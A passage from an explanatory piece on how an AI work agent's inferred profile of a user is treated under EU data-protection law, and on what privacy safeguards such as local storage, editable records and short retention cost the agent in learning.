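| Correction (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | "Skips tests under pressure" is partly an opinion, so it is hard to prove wrong |
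| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion if, for example, the data are no longer needed or their use was unlawful | The agent may infer the same thing again from her later work |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling that relies on the organisation's "legitimate interests" | The organisation can refuse if it shows compelling reasons |

These rights cover inferences as well as facts that she supplied. European regulators regard inferences as "new" personal data that people have not directly provided, according to WilmerHale's *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling*. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) apply correction and erasure both to the data behind a profile and to the profile itself. The European Data Protection Board, the regulators' current joint body, has endorsed these guidelines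 (*Automated decision-making and profiling*).

The guidelines give the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The prediction isn't inaccurate just because the patient never becomes ill, but the patient may add a statement to it. Similarly, Ines might not be able to get "accepts rushed work on Fridays" deleted as false, but she could add that it applies only to rota notes. If the agent had stored the events separately from its guess about them, she could more easily dispute the guess without denying the events.

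The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, is mainly responsible for it. If Ines's company bought the agent for its staff, the company is normally the controller, and the supplier is a processor that acts on the company's instructions. If the supplier uses her profile for its own purposes, such as developing other products, it becomes a controller for that use. If she signed up for the agent herself, the supplier is more likely to be the controller.

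Ines has to send her requests to her employer, who may be the person she least wants to read the profile. Her consent is a weak justification for keeping the profile, since employees can't always refuse freely. If the company relies on its legitimate interests instead, she gains the right to object. EU countries can add their own rules for employment. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) contains the same right to correction, but the EU text may change. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) marks amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

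### What the safeguards cost in learning

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage | A provider that hosts the records | Starting estimates based on other users |
| Readable, editable record | False entries that Ines can't dispute | Unflattering but accurate entries |
| Separate store per person | Colleagues who share the agent | Standards that a colleague has already taught it |
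| Short retention | Anyone who looks later | Evidence from rare tasks |
| Rules without reasons | Readers looking for motives | Where a rule applies and when it ends |

Storing data locally doesn't have to reduce what an agent learns about one person. In a small trial reported in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 people kept their Amazon and Google histories on their own computers. Agents that used both histories included something the person later bought in their top five guesses in 90.0% of cases, compared with 86.6% for Amazon data alone. People may be more willing to combine their data if they keep control of it. But the agents used Claude models, which run on remote servers, so the data given to the models still left people's computers. The researchers first removed or obscured sensitive details.

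The supplier would also lose the averages it uses for its first guesses. If that raised the standard deviation of the agent's starting belief about Ines's bar for board papers from 15 to 25, its first target would rise from 70.1 to 76.9, and it would probably check more than she needs. After four corrections, the standard deviation would be 9.3 instead of 8.3, so the loss would mostly affect the first few tasks.

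A readable record matters because users of ChatGPT's memory have an incomplete idea of what it stores, according to studies cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. But if Ines can read her record, she might delete "typos are fine in travel notes" because it looks careless, and then wait longer for every note. Anyone else who opens the file can read it as easily as she can.

If the agent keeps a separate store for each person who assigns it work, Tomas has to teach it that figures must match the accounts, even though Ines has already done so. The company could avoid this by keeping rules for everyone in a shared file and only personal standards in separate stores. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues study a similar division by subject, which would keep Ines's standards for releases out of messages about a lease.

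Short retention limits learning most on rare tasks. With a 30-day limit, the agent would have only about three of Ines's board papers to learn from. The standard deviation of its estimate of her bar would never fall below about 9, whereas sixteen cases would reduce it to 4.7. The agent could delete the cases and keep only the running estimate, which loses no precision while her bar stays the same. But it could then no longer check her original words if the record became distorted.

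The last safeguard is to store a rule without the reason for it. The agent records "check figures in board papers against the accounts" but not that Ines is afraid of looking careless in front of the board. This discloses less, and a rule about work is less likely to read as a judgement of the person. Without the reason, though, the agent can't tell whether the rule covers a paper for the auditors, or whether a stricter rule from the audit week still applies. Storing a condition such as "until the audit ends on 14 March" partly solves this, because it tells the agent when the rule stops without recording why Ines wanted it.
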